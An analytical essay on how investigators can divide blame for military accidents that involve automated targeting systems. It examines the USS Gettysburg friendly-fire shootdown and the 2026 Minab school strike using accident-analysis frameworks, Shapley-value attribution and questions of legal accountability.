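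This last question is a form of the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened had one factor been absent. The test can fail when two factors are each enough to cause the harm. Suppose a database wrongly lists a farm as a barracks, the image software independently makes the same mistake, and either error is enough for staff to order a strike. If investigators imagine the case without one of the errors, the strike still happens, so neither error passes the test. They have to imagine it without both to see that the errors mattered.

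| Evidence | Cause it points to | What to check before concluding |
|---|---|---|
| One crew skipped a step that other crews follow under the same workload, and the step would have caught the error | Out-of-procedure use | Whether the crew had trained on the step |
| Crews followed the procedures and the software matched its test results, but real targets were much rarer than in the tests | Suitability misjudgement | Whether anyone gave the commander the test conditions |
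| Different units got the same wrong output in tested conditions | Latent design flaw | Whether they shared a database or a recent update |
| The output was right, but several trained crews misread it in the same way | Latent design flaw in the display | Whether all the crews had the same poor training |
| Crews began to skip a check after a commander raised the quota | Out-of-procedure use and suitability misjudgement | How long the check takes and how many people were on duty |
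| A crew switched off a protection and so exposed a software fault | Out-of-procedure use and latent design flaw | Whether the manual explained what else depended on the protection |
| A crew followed the procedures in a new region, where a hidden fault took effect | Suitability misjudgement and latent design flaw | Whether anyone tested the system there first |
| Testers had recorded the fault, but no warning reached the unit | A known flaw that someone accepted or failed to pass on | Who decided to field the system, and on what evidence |

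### The USS *Gettysburg*

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind a second jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The captain decided to fire, using information from Aegis, the family of rule-based combat software that the *Vincennes* carried in 1988. Texas Standard reported that the *Gettysburg* had the latest version.

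The Navy built Aegis for work such as defending a carrier against cruise missiles. But the crew also had to tell missiles from friendly jets, and two of the systems it needed for this were unreliable: identification friend or foe (IFF) and Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16 had suffered regular outages for weeks and failed for about three hours that evening. Even if tests had shown that crews could identify jets with both systems working, those results would not have applied to the conditions that night.

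A senior officer told reporters that the crew had not followed procedures and had provided too little "forceful backup", which means speaking up when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The crew had also had little practice with the rest of the carrier's group, operating with it on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. An official told investigators he would have liked a joint training voyage longer than two days, because the ships had no chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

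The equipment did not work as it should have. Sailors on watch described IFF data that was out of date or did not match other tracks. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning and did not know that the IFF system was faulty. The jets appeared as unknown contacts. Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF software problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults.

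The fault may have been only partly latent. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation, reports that the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the cruiser's core interoperability system early in the deployment. People had known about the symptoms for weeks, but apparently nobody understood the extent of the software problem until after the shootdown.

Commanders made the crew's job harder. The cruiser was responsible for the group's air defence but did not take part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The carrier air wing's briefing on air defence had not been fully approved and did not reach every unit. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, commanders switched some strike jets to defending the ships, which surprised the captain so much that he called his superiors. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total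 risk from the group's equipment problems and limited proficiency.

The investigators thought a better crew would have held its fire. *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (Task & Purpose, 2025) quotes their finding that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". Working IFF would probably also have prevented it, and a warning at the change of shift might have. Poor crew performance, the software fault and the failure to pass on a known problem therefore all seem to pass the but-for test.

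The investigators also concluded that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. That conclusion depends on very short intervals. Air Force Times reports that the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, and that the group's staff first saw a sign of friendly fire during that time. The officer supervising the watch then gave no order to cease fire or abandon an engagement for almost five minutes. Most of that delay could not have affected the second jet, because the missile had already passed it, but the delay endangered a third jet that the cruiser had targeted but did not fire on.

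Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators blamed the captain most, calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", and also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The evidence supports some of this blame, but the shootdown clearly had a mixture of causes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes it to shortages of joint training, backup and cohesion and leaves out the IFF and Link 16 faults. Someone who read only that summary would retrain the crews but leave the software as it was. The Navy retrained the crews and changed the software, but it redacted the accountability findings, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how it weighed the training problems against the software faults.

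### Three frameworks for analysing accidents

Accident analysts have more formal methods than a list of questions, and Reason's is the best known. He pictured an organisation's defences as layers with holes in them, like slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. He called the mistakes of people directly operating a system active failures, because their effects appear at once. Latent conditions, such as thin staffing or a poor design, can exist for years before they contribute to an accident. This category is broader than the latent design flaws discussed here and would include a commander's impossible quota.

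On the *Gettysburg*, an analyst using this model would list the defences and ask why each had failed. TWZ's account adds two weakened defences to the list. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar. The model helps keep an analyst from ending the inquiry with the captain. It is less helpful for explaining how one hole causes another. For example, a late shipment may have weakened two of the Patriot battery's safeguards before the Tornado shootdown, but the model would show only holes in two separate slices.

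The Pentagon's standard scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), turns Reason's ideas into categories. According to Lilienthal, it began in US naval aviation, where new remedies had reduced mechanical accidents more than those caused by human error. Flight surgeons and psychologists at the Navy's safety centre devised four levels. The analyst starts with the unsafe act, either an error or a violation, and then looks for preconditions such as fatigue, for failures of supervision, and for failures in the wider organisation. The Pentagon's version has detailed codes at each level.

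An analyst applying HFACS to the drone mishap would class the skipped check as a violation, the crew's tiredness as a precondition and the quota as a supervisory failure. The dust-plume flaw has no obvious category. A confusing screen can count as part of the crew's technological environment, but HFACS is meant to explain human behaviour, and the neural network responds to dust regardless of who is watching the screen. HFACS therefore tends to find human and supervisory causes. Its great advantage is that analysts can count how often the same code appears across hundreds of mishaps.

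Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem in her System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). Lawmakers, commanders, operators and software each constrain the level below them and need feedback about what it is doing. Each also acts on a model of the situation, which may be a person's beliefs or a computer's data. Accidents happen when the control or feedback is inadequate, often because one of those models no longer matches the situation, and they can happen without any component breaking.

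Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) applies STAMP to accidents that have already happened. Analysts identify the hazard and the constraints that should have prevented it, draw the control structure, and examine what each part did and why that seemed right at the time. They then look for weaknesses that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication, and recommend changes. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson works through the 1994 shootdown of two Black Hawks over Iraq this way.

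CAST suits the *Gettysburg* case well. According to Air Force Times, investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Observers on the ship also thought all the friendly jets had landed. A CAST analyst would ask why nothing corrected these beliefs, and would soon find that fault reports never went up the chain and that a shift took over without a warning. Analysts using CAST tend to find missing feedback and mistaken beliefs at every level. But the method is slow and doesn't rank findings, so a commander may receive forty recommendations without knowing which to carry out first.

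### Measuring whether analysts agree

Two analysts using a reliable framework would find the same causes in the same evidence. A simple agreement rate can be high even when they do not. Suppose two analysts each choose five cause codes from a list of 100 and have none in common. They agree that 90 codes do not apply, so their agreement rate is 90 per cent, although they disagree about every cause. A stricter measure counts only the ten codes that at least one of them chose, which puts their agreement at zero.

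If analysts applied HFACS codes differently, counts of a code across many mishaps would mean little, which would undermine the main advantage of HFACS. When one board attributes a mishap to "inadequate supervision" and another attributes a similar one to "organisational climate", the boards may have classified the same kind of cause differently.

Agreement between boards is harder to measure with CAST, because its output is a diagram and a narrative. Agreement would also not prove that any of these methods is right, since boards that shared a habit of blaming the crew would agree closely too.

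### An invented example with 1,000 replays

Even if investigators knew exactly how the causes interact, they would still face a problem. In this invented example, they rebuild the drone mission in a perfect simulator, where they can switch three factors on or off: the operator's skipped thermal check, command's assignment to farmland at harvest time, and the dust-plume flaw in the design. They replay each combination 1,000 times and count how often shells hit a tractor.

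| Factors present | Failures per 1,000 replays |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Any one | 5 |
| Operator and command | 20 |
| Operator and design | 40 |
| Command and design | 20 |
| All three | 100 |

The real mission had all three factors. If the investigators remove the operator factor, failures fall from 100 to 20, so a proper thermal check would have prevented 80. Removing the command factor prevents 60, and removing the design factor prevents 80. These figures add up to 220, but the three factors together add only 99 failures compared with the replays that had none of them. The sum is larger because many failures need two or three factors together and are counted once for each factor. The developer, the commander's lawyer and the crew's lawyer could therefore each use a true figure to blame someone else.

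In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total, originally for sharing the gains from cooperation. The investigators add the factors one at a time, note how much each raises the count, and repeat for all six possible orders.

| Order in which factors are added | Operator | Command | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, command, design | 4 | 15 | 80 |
| Operator, design, command | 4 | 60 | 35 |
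| Command, operator, design | 15 | 4 | 80 |
| Command, design, operator | 80 | 4 | 15 |
| Design, operator, command | 35 | 60 | 4 |
| Design, command, operator | 80 | 15 | 4 |
| Average | 36.3 | 26.3 | 36.3 |

Each row adds up to 99, as do the averages before rounding. The average, called the Shapley value, treats the factors evenly and counts no failure twice.

The method still does not settle who is to blame. It gives every order of the three causes the same weight, but in fact the software flaw came first, then the commander's decision, then the skipped check. Counting the causes in that order attributes 80 of the 99 extra failures to the crew and only 4 to the designers. Someone defending the crew could reply that acting last does not make them more blameworthy.

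The shares also depend on how the investigators divide up the factors. Suppose the design factor consists of two errors, one in the training footage and one in the test plan, and has its effect only when both are present. If the investigators list the errors separately and calculate the Shapley value for four factors, the combined share for design rises from 36.3 to 49, even though the accident is the same. The operator's share falls to 28.3 and command's to 21.7.

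Investigators also need to establish whether the factors were independent. If the crew skipped the check only because the commander's quota left no time for it, a different command decision would have removed both the quota and the skipped check. Only the design flaw would then remain, with 5 failures, so the commander could have prevented the other 95.

These calculations also leave out what people knew. Kate Devitt, a researcher at the University of Queensland, uses the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI (2023) to separate causal responsibility, meaning what made an event happen, from moral responsibility, legal liability and the duties that come with a role. In her account, people who lacked relevant information are not morally to blame unless they kept themselves from getting it. A crew never taught about the thermal check might therefore have a causal share of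 36.3 and no moral blame. The *Gettysburg*'s captain is a harder case because investigators accepted that some of the earlier decisions constraining him were beyond his control, but thought he could have understood and mitigated both the equipment faults and his crew's weaknesses.

### Normal accidents and the reply

In the replay example, each factor alone adds only 4 failures, or 12 for all three. The other 87 come from combinations. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who set out normal accidents theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), thought this was typical of complex, tightly coupled systems, whose parts affect one another in unexpected ways. Blaming a single part or person for an accident in such a system makes little sense, because the accident came from the interaction. *Machine Failing* gives the example of a 1979 false warning of a Soviet nuclear attack, which involved a training tape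 and a momentary circuit failure at the same time.

Perrow also thought that reorganisation could not solve the problem. A tightly coupled system needs central control because there is no time for debate, but a complex system needs decisions made by people on the spot who understand what is going wrong, and an organisation cannot fully do both. A ship defending against enemy missiles while friendly jets fly in the same airspace seems to fit his description closely.

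Researchers on high-reliability organisations found that authority on US aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines moved between senior officers and experienced juniors as the situation changed. *Machine Failing* notes that these researchers count experienced operators' freedom to bypass certain bureaucratic procedures as one source of safety. On this view, investigators should not assume that any departure from procedure they find contributed to the mishap.

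The *Truman*'s deployment is a difficult case for this reply, because a carrier group of the kind these researchers admired lost three jets in about five months and collided with a merchant ship. They could answer that the group lacked the conditions they consider necessary, such as long practice together and people willing to challenge a senior officer, and the Navy's findings support them. But researchers could explain away any accident this way if they can decide only afterwards that an organisation was never highly reliable.

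Perrow seems right that there is no single correct way to divide responsibility for such an accident. Investigators can still say what to fix. In the replay example, removing any one factor prevents at least 60 of the 100 failures, however they divide the responsibility. They can therefore choose the change that is quickest, cheapest or most likely to last. But a successful fix doesn't show that the people it affected were the ones to blame.

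### Hindsight and the appeal of human error

Knowing the outcome makes the warnings look clearer than they were. When investigators write that watchstanders across the *Gettysburg*'s group had enough information, they may be combining facts that were on different screens in different ships, and that no one person had in full. To limit hindsight bias, investigators can reconstruct what each person saw, minute by minute, and ask outside operators to judge the decision before telling them the outcome.

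Besides hindsight, Lilienthal lists three biases that lead analysts to blame human error and look no further. Anchoring is relying too heavily on one piece of information, often the first to arrive. Confirmation bias leads people to look for evidence of what they already believe, and framing makes their conclusions depend on how the facts are presented. Programme managers also have a motive to blame human error, because posters, penalties and online courses cost much less than new software and do not delay a weapon.

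Lilienthal's main example is the American B-17 bomber of the Second World War. Pilots kept landing with their wheels up because they had moved the wing flap switch instead of the landing gear switch. Commanders ordered more training. Engineers then noticed that the two switches were close together and felt the same, and gave them different shapes. He writes that the accidents fell to zero overnight, which may be an exaggeration, but the redesign clearly addressed a problem that training had not.

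He describes a similar sequence in American cars with an unusual electronic gear lever, which returned to the same position whatever gear the driver chose. Drivers got out thinking they had left the car in "park", and it rolled away. In May 2016 owners received a card telling them to check the display and apply the parking brake. The following month the regulator announced a recall of more than 1.1 million vehicles to install new software.

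People can also blame the machine too quickly. In March 2026, during the Iran war, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) stated that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets. Within days, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the incident to AI and reported a general view that a Patriot missile was responsible, though it said the cause might never be known. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that its sources suspected a crewed Kuwaiti fighter instead.

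In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that Congressional Research Service data listed the three US F-15Es as friendly-fire losses. This confirms that friendly forces fired on the jets, but not why. Public evidence does not establish that AI, or even Patriot, was involved, so the case should not count as evidence for any of the three causes.

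### Services that judge themselves and contractors nobody can sue

Armed forces usually investigate their own commanders, which gives them a reason to look less closely at who chose the task and the pace. A recent US Army inquiry shows how this can affect a verdict, although it concerned an enemy attack rather than an AI system. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Port Shuaiba, Kuwait. The Army's report concluded that "every effort was made to prevent injury and loss of life", according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*.

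Some soldiers' sworn statements in the same report conflict with that conclusion (The Straits Times, *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait*, 2026). Survivors said commanders had ignored warnings that the port was poorly defended. The inquiry recommended no discipline, but an official said that identifying misconduct would have required a different type of investigation (IBTimes UK, *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*). The inquiry therefore did not settle whether the commanders committed misconduct.

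The *Gettysburg* inquiry did better in this respect. The admiral who oversaw it commanded a different carrier strike group, and Wikoff admitted his own failure when he signed it. Still, both men were Navy officers, and the Navy kept the disciplinary results secret. It is unclear even why the captain left his post. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him in January 2025, but The Washington Times describes the end of a standard two-year tour and notes that the redacted report does not show whether he lost the post for cause. Outside investigators may interpret the same facts differently, as the civilian investigators of the *McCain* collision did with the ship's touch screens.

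Lawsuits might expose design flaws that a military service overlooks, because lawyers can demand a company's documents and question its engineers under oath. But American law allows few suits over military equipment. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of any dangers it knew about but the government did not. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over the *Vincennes* shootdown against the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis, largely because the case arose from combat.

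These limits exist because the government often chooses a risky design deliberately, and because contractors facing large claims would pass the cost back to it. The duty to warn also gives a company some reason to disclose the hazards it finds. But the rule lets a contractor defend itself largely by showing that it met the specification, even when the specification is the problem, as it was with Watchkeeper's landing logic. Devitt expects society to punish operators after AI-related harm, while those who create, deploy and maintain the systems face little accountability. Investigators can reduce that risk by examining the specification as closely as they examine the crew, and by recording who wrote it, who approved it and what they knew about the people who would use the system.

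## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The Pentagon opened a full inquiry in March, but no report had appeared in news coverage by 4 December. The most detailed account comes from officials in that inquiry who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times carried Bloomberg's investigation as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The officials described smaller failures that added up, including an old target record that nobody had corrected, hurried planning and too much reliance on the Maven Smart System.

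Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data, some of it processed by machine learning. According to public accounts, the school building's database entry was out of date. The accounts do not attribute the strike to an image-recognition model mistaking the school for a barracks, so the case provides little evidence about Maven's recognition accuracy. Its lessons apply to any targeting process that relies on stored records, with or without machine learning.

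Counts of the dead differ. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's general prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in early April: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to *UN Finds 'Reasonable Grounds' for US War Crimes in Iran* by Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet close to Hezbollah. Bloomberg also reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

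Other totals are higher. Iranian state media reported 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and Crootof wrote in April of at least 175. These may be early counts that later articles repeated, since the prosecutor's total is lower and itemised. But as of September there had been no final accounting, according to the Associated Press story in Gulf News.

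### How the school became a target

The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that builders had put up walls and separate entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a Reuters finding that the school also appeared in Iranian business listings. The conversion was visible to outsiders for at least eight years before the strike.

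The next steps are less certain because they rest on what unnamed officials told reporters. One American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and made notes on them. The analyst's system was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which staff use for targeting. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

In late February 2026, the Pentagon wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's naval division was high on US Central Command's target list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. It is unclear how much this was due to the software's ranking rather than a planner's choice.

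Several groups should then have examined the target. Albergotti's sources said that Central Command builds its list of fixed targets over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise it. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers would normally look at each target again. If something seemed odd, they could ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images. The sources were describing the usual practice, and it is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison for Minab.

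Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from the civilian-harm team examined the site before the strike. The team's reviews were optional but had become routine. They included mapping the civilian surroundings and developing less risky ways to attack. The officials attributed the team's absence to Hegseth's staff cuts and a decision not to involve it in planning.

People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that the cuts had removed roughly 90 per cent of staff across several civilian-harm teams, leaving fewer than 20 people. Crootof writes that the Pentagon had hired about 166 people for this work under the previous administration, which fits that estimate. The inspector general's review also documents the programme's decline, but not its effect on this target. It is uncertain whether a civilian-harm review would have saved the school. A reviewer checking a recent image might well have noticed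 the playground, but one relying on the database would have seen a military facility.

The same problem could have affected every later stage, because reviewers who all rely on one database entry share its error, however many there are. For example, a lawyer can competently apply the law to a target listed as a "naval facility" and still approve a strike on a school.

### The inquiry's status

An initial internal review concluded by early March that American forces were probably responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, then ordered the full investigation. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the inquiry had been almost complete for several months.

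In June, senators sought to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its findings on the strike, as ABC News reported in *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In mid-October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Straits Times carried the story as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official responded that the investigation was continuing and there was nothing to announce.

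The elections passed without a release. On 10 November the House blocked a resolution to impeach Hegseth that cited cuts to civilian-harm work made before the strike, according to The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026). Later that month, the Pentagon had still given no reason for the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Atlantic.

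The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In June, President Trump, citing an investigation, said nobody had attacked the school on purpose. In July, he told Fox News he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

### Competing explanations

Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told Albergotti in March that the people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and maintain target lists were to blame. They said analysts had missed the changes at the site, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people. He also says the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site that the military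 already knew about.

This explains well where the error came from, but not why nobody corrected it before launch. Albergotti thinks reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images. But a single recent picture showing the painted walls and play markings might have been enough to raise doubts. His claim about AI is also hypothetical. Software that could have found the school would not have helped if nobody ran it on the site, or if it only repeated the database's contents.

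The officials in the inquiry agreed that the intelligence was outdated, but they also faulted later decisions. The administration demanded an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. The officials said that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven's AI.

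The officials' account is compatible with most of Albergotti's. Some people could have left the wrong label in the database, and others could have failed to question it because it reached them through Maven. A correct label would almost certainly have kept the school off the list, while a slower review might have. The officials had direct knowledge of the inquiry, so their account carries more weight than a description of usual practice. But they could share only limited information, and outsiders cannot check their judgement that reliance on Maven was excessive.

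A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said that the government has primary responsibility for data quality. Palantir may be right about what its contract requires, but software can meet its contract and still make an old record look current. Palantir also has an interest in denying fault, and the public has no logs to check the denial against.

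Crootof objects to treating AI as the main question. In April, she wrote that bad data had probably led to the strike and that the Pentagon's process for selecting targets was deeply flawed. AI can spread an error through more decisions, faster, and make people more confident in it, but American forces had made similar mistakes before. She cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification had caused half of the civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan.

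She thinks putting a person in the loop is not enough, because automation bias or confirmation bias can mislead that person. She wants designers to plan the whole decision process around the weaknesses of both people and machines. She also wants a way to compensate civilians for wartime accidents, partly because it would give armed forces more reason to prevent such accidents. Neither international nor American law currently gives the victims a remedy.

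Her argument fits what officials later said about the disconnected note and the missing review. It is less useful for deciding what to fix, because a flawed process could involve misuse, misjudgement or design flaws. She also claims that the Pentagon shut down its civilian-harm institutions, but the inspector general found that parts of a reduced programme remained.

### The UN findings

In September, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reached the harsher conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Its investigators identified the weapon as an American Tomahawk, concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and found no evidence of military use. The findings are not legally binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction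 requires.

According to the mission, the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, so this was not a stray shot at the base next door. But the planners had apparently relied on outdated intelligence, and may have believed the building was something other than a school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission concluded that the US "intentionally targeted a school building", which could wrongly suggest that the mission found the planners knew it was a school.

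The mission's case depends on recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission's finding that the US was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Outsiders cannot yet tell who knew of this risk. The 2019 analyst knew that the site had changed but may have had no part in the strike, and the 2026 planners may never have seen the analyst's note. The mission's conclusion would be much stronger if commanders knew that nobody had checked the older records and went ahead anyway.

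The mission also reported that the US had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials in the Pentagon's inquiry traced the strike to the site's old classification. Both could be true, but the remedies differ. Updating the database would correct the classification but would not show whether the commander was there. A report of his whereabouts can be wrong within hours, so staff would have to check it against fresh surveillance.

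The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly accused the council of "spouting unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility because the council was biased. Neither statement addressed the evidence about the building. However, the mission relied partly on the Pentagon's internal investigations, so its agreement with the anonymous officials about outdated intelligence is weaker confirmation than it appears.

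### Testing the three causes

Out-of-procedure use is the cause with the least public evidence. The civilian-harm review was not mandatory, so skipping it broke no rule. The case for this cause would be strong if Central Command's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) required staff to examine a recent image of every target and somebody approved the Minab target without doing so, but nobody has published those procedures.

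There is better evidence of a suitability misjudgement. Commanders gave their staff a large list and little time, left out the civilian-harm team, and may have assumed that Maven made the pace safe. Hurry cannot explain the old label on the Minab record, which had already been wrong for years, when analysts had much more time. But it could explain why nobody caught the error in the final days, when staff had to look at this site because they were about to attack it.

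A basic check may not have taken long. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 targets had records more than five years old and that an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare each record with a new image. That would be 50 hours of work, which ten analysts could finish in five hours. The real numbers are not public and could be much worse. But if they were similar, even a hurried commander could have made time for the check if told it was necessary.

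It also matters whether commanders thought that all the old records had been reviewed again, or knew that some had not and accepted the danger to preserve surprise. Better information about Maven would have helped only commanders who wrongly believed the review was complete.

The clearest sign of a design flaw is that an analyst recorded a warning in one system while the people choosing targets used another. This is an integration fault even if both systems worked as their engineers intended. But if the people responsible knew that analysts' remarks never reached the targeting database, they had accepted a known flaw rather than failed to notice a hidden one.

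The label is harder to classify. A record that was accurate when an analyst entered it can become false after builders put up a wall, so testers who checked the database before the conversion would have found nothing wrong. The missing feature may have been an expiry date, which would force someone to look at a site again after a set time. Engineers could add this simple written rule without machine learning.

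On the present evidence, the best explanation is a combination of flaws in the data and its connections and a misjudgement of how quickly staff could verify targets. The evidence for the data problem is stronger, because satellite images show the conversion and several accounts agree that the intelligence was old. The claim that the pace was misjudged relies much more on the anonymous officials.

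### What staff expected of Maven

The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target, but they did not know why. The two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said users of such tools quite often develop an understanding of them that differs from the contract.

If users had learned in training that Maven did not check the age of intelligence, relying on it to do so was out-of-procedure use. If nobody had told them, their commanders had failed to explain the system's limits. The software could also have created the expectation, since a screen that combines many sources into one clean target file may lead users to assume the sources have been checked against one another. That would be a design gap, even if the contract never mentioned stale data.

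More than one of these could be true. A particular set of records would help investigators decide.

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Maven's contract and specification | Whether the government had asked for a check on old or conflicting intelligence. If it had, and the check did not work, there was a fault in the software. |
| TTPs in force on 28 February | Whether staff had to confirm the date of each record themselves. If so, relying on Maven was out-of-procedure use. |
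| Training courses and command briefings | Whether anybody had explained the limit, or had wrongly described Maven as checking the intelligence. |
| The target file as users saw it | Whether the screen showed when someone had last reviewed the site. A missing date would point to a design gap. |
| Logs of earlier alerts | Whether Maven had flagged other old records. If it had, users could reasonably have taken its silence about Minab as a good sign. |
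| Access records for the 2019 note | Whether anyone who worked on the target could have opened the note, and whether anyone did. |

Messages between users and Palantir's support staff could also help show whether the company knew about the misunderstanding. Palantir employs people with high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running. If users had asked them about stale data before the war, the company may have known; otherwise, it may have had no reason to correct the misunderstanding.

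After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. The new functions are evidence that a remedy may be possible, but they do not prove that the earlier version was defective, because a company can improve a product after an accident that somebody else caused. Similarly, American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of negligence or a defect, though they can accept it as evidence that a disputed precaution was feasible.

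Investigators could learn more by running the new check on the Minab file exactly as it stood on 27 February. They would also need to know how often the check flags records that are up to date. Suppose that five of 1,000 records are out of date, and that the check finds four of them but also flags 5 per cent of the 995 current records. Only four of about 54 flags would be right, so busy staff may start to dismiss them. But a high share of false alarms is tolerable when each requires only a second look at a photograph. At 15 minutes each, the flags would take less than 14 hours to clear, compared with 50 hours to review all the old records in the earlier example.

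Even with that test, one strike could not establish whether Maven makes such errors more or less common. According to 72news.ru, the Pentagon announced that 13,000 targets had been hit in the first weeks of the war, but the public does not know how many were wrong. There is also no comparable figure for target lists that staff prepared without Maven. If Maven halved the share of wrong targets but let commanders strike four times as many targets, the number of mistaken strikes would still double.

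The inquiry's report may answer some of these questions if it is published. Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency, but officials have not said how much of the report they will release. In October, the House defence bill contained a provision that would give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days, but only after the Pentagon declared the investigation complete. The provision would not necessarily make the report public. A released summary could attribute the strike to "over-reliance on AI" but omit the TTPs and the logs, and readers could not tell whether the staff had ignored a limit or had never heard of it.
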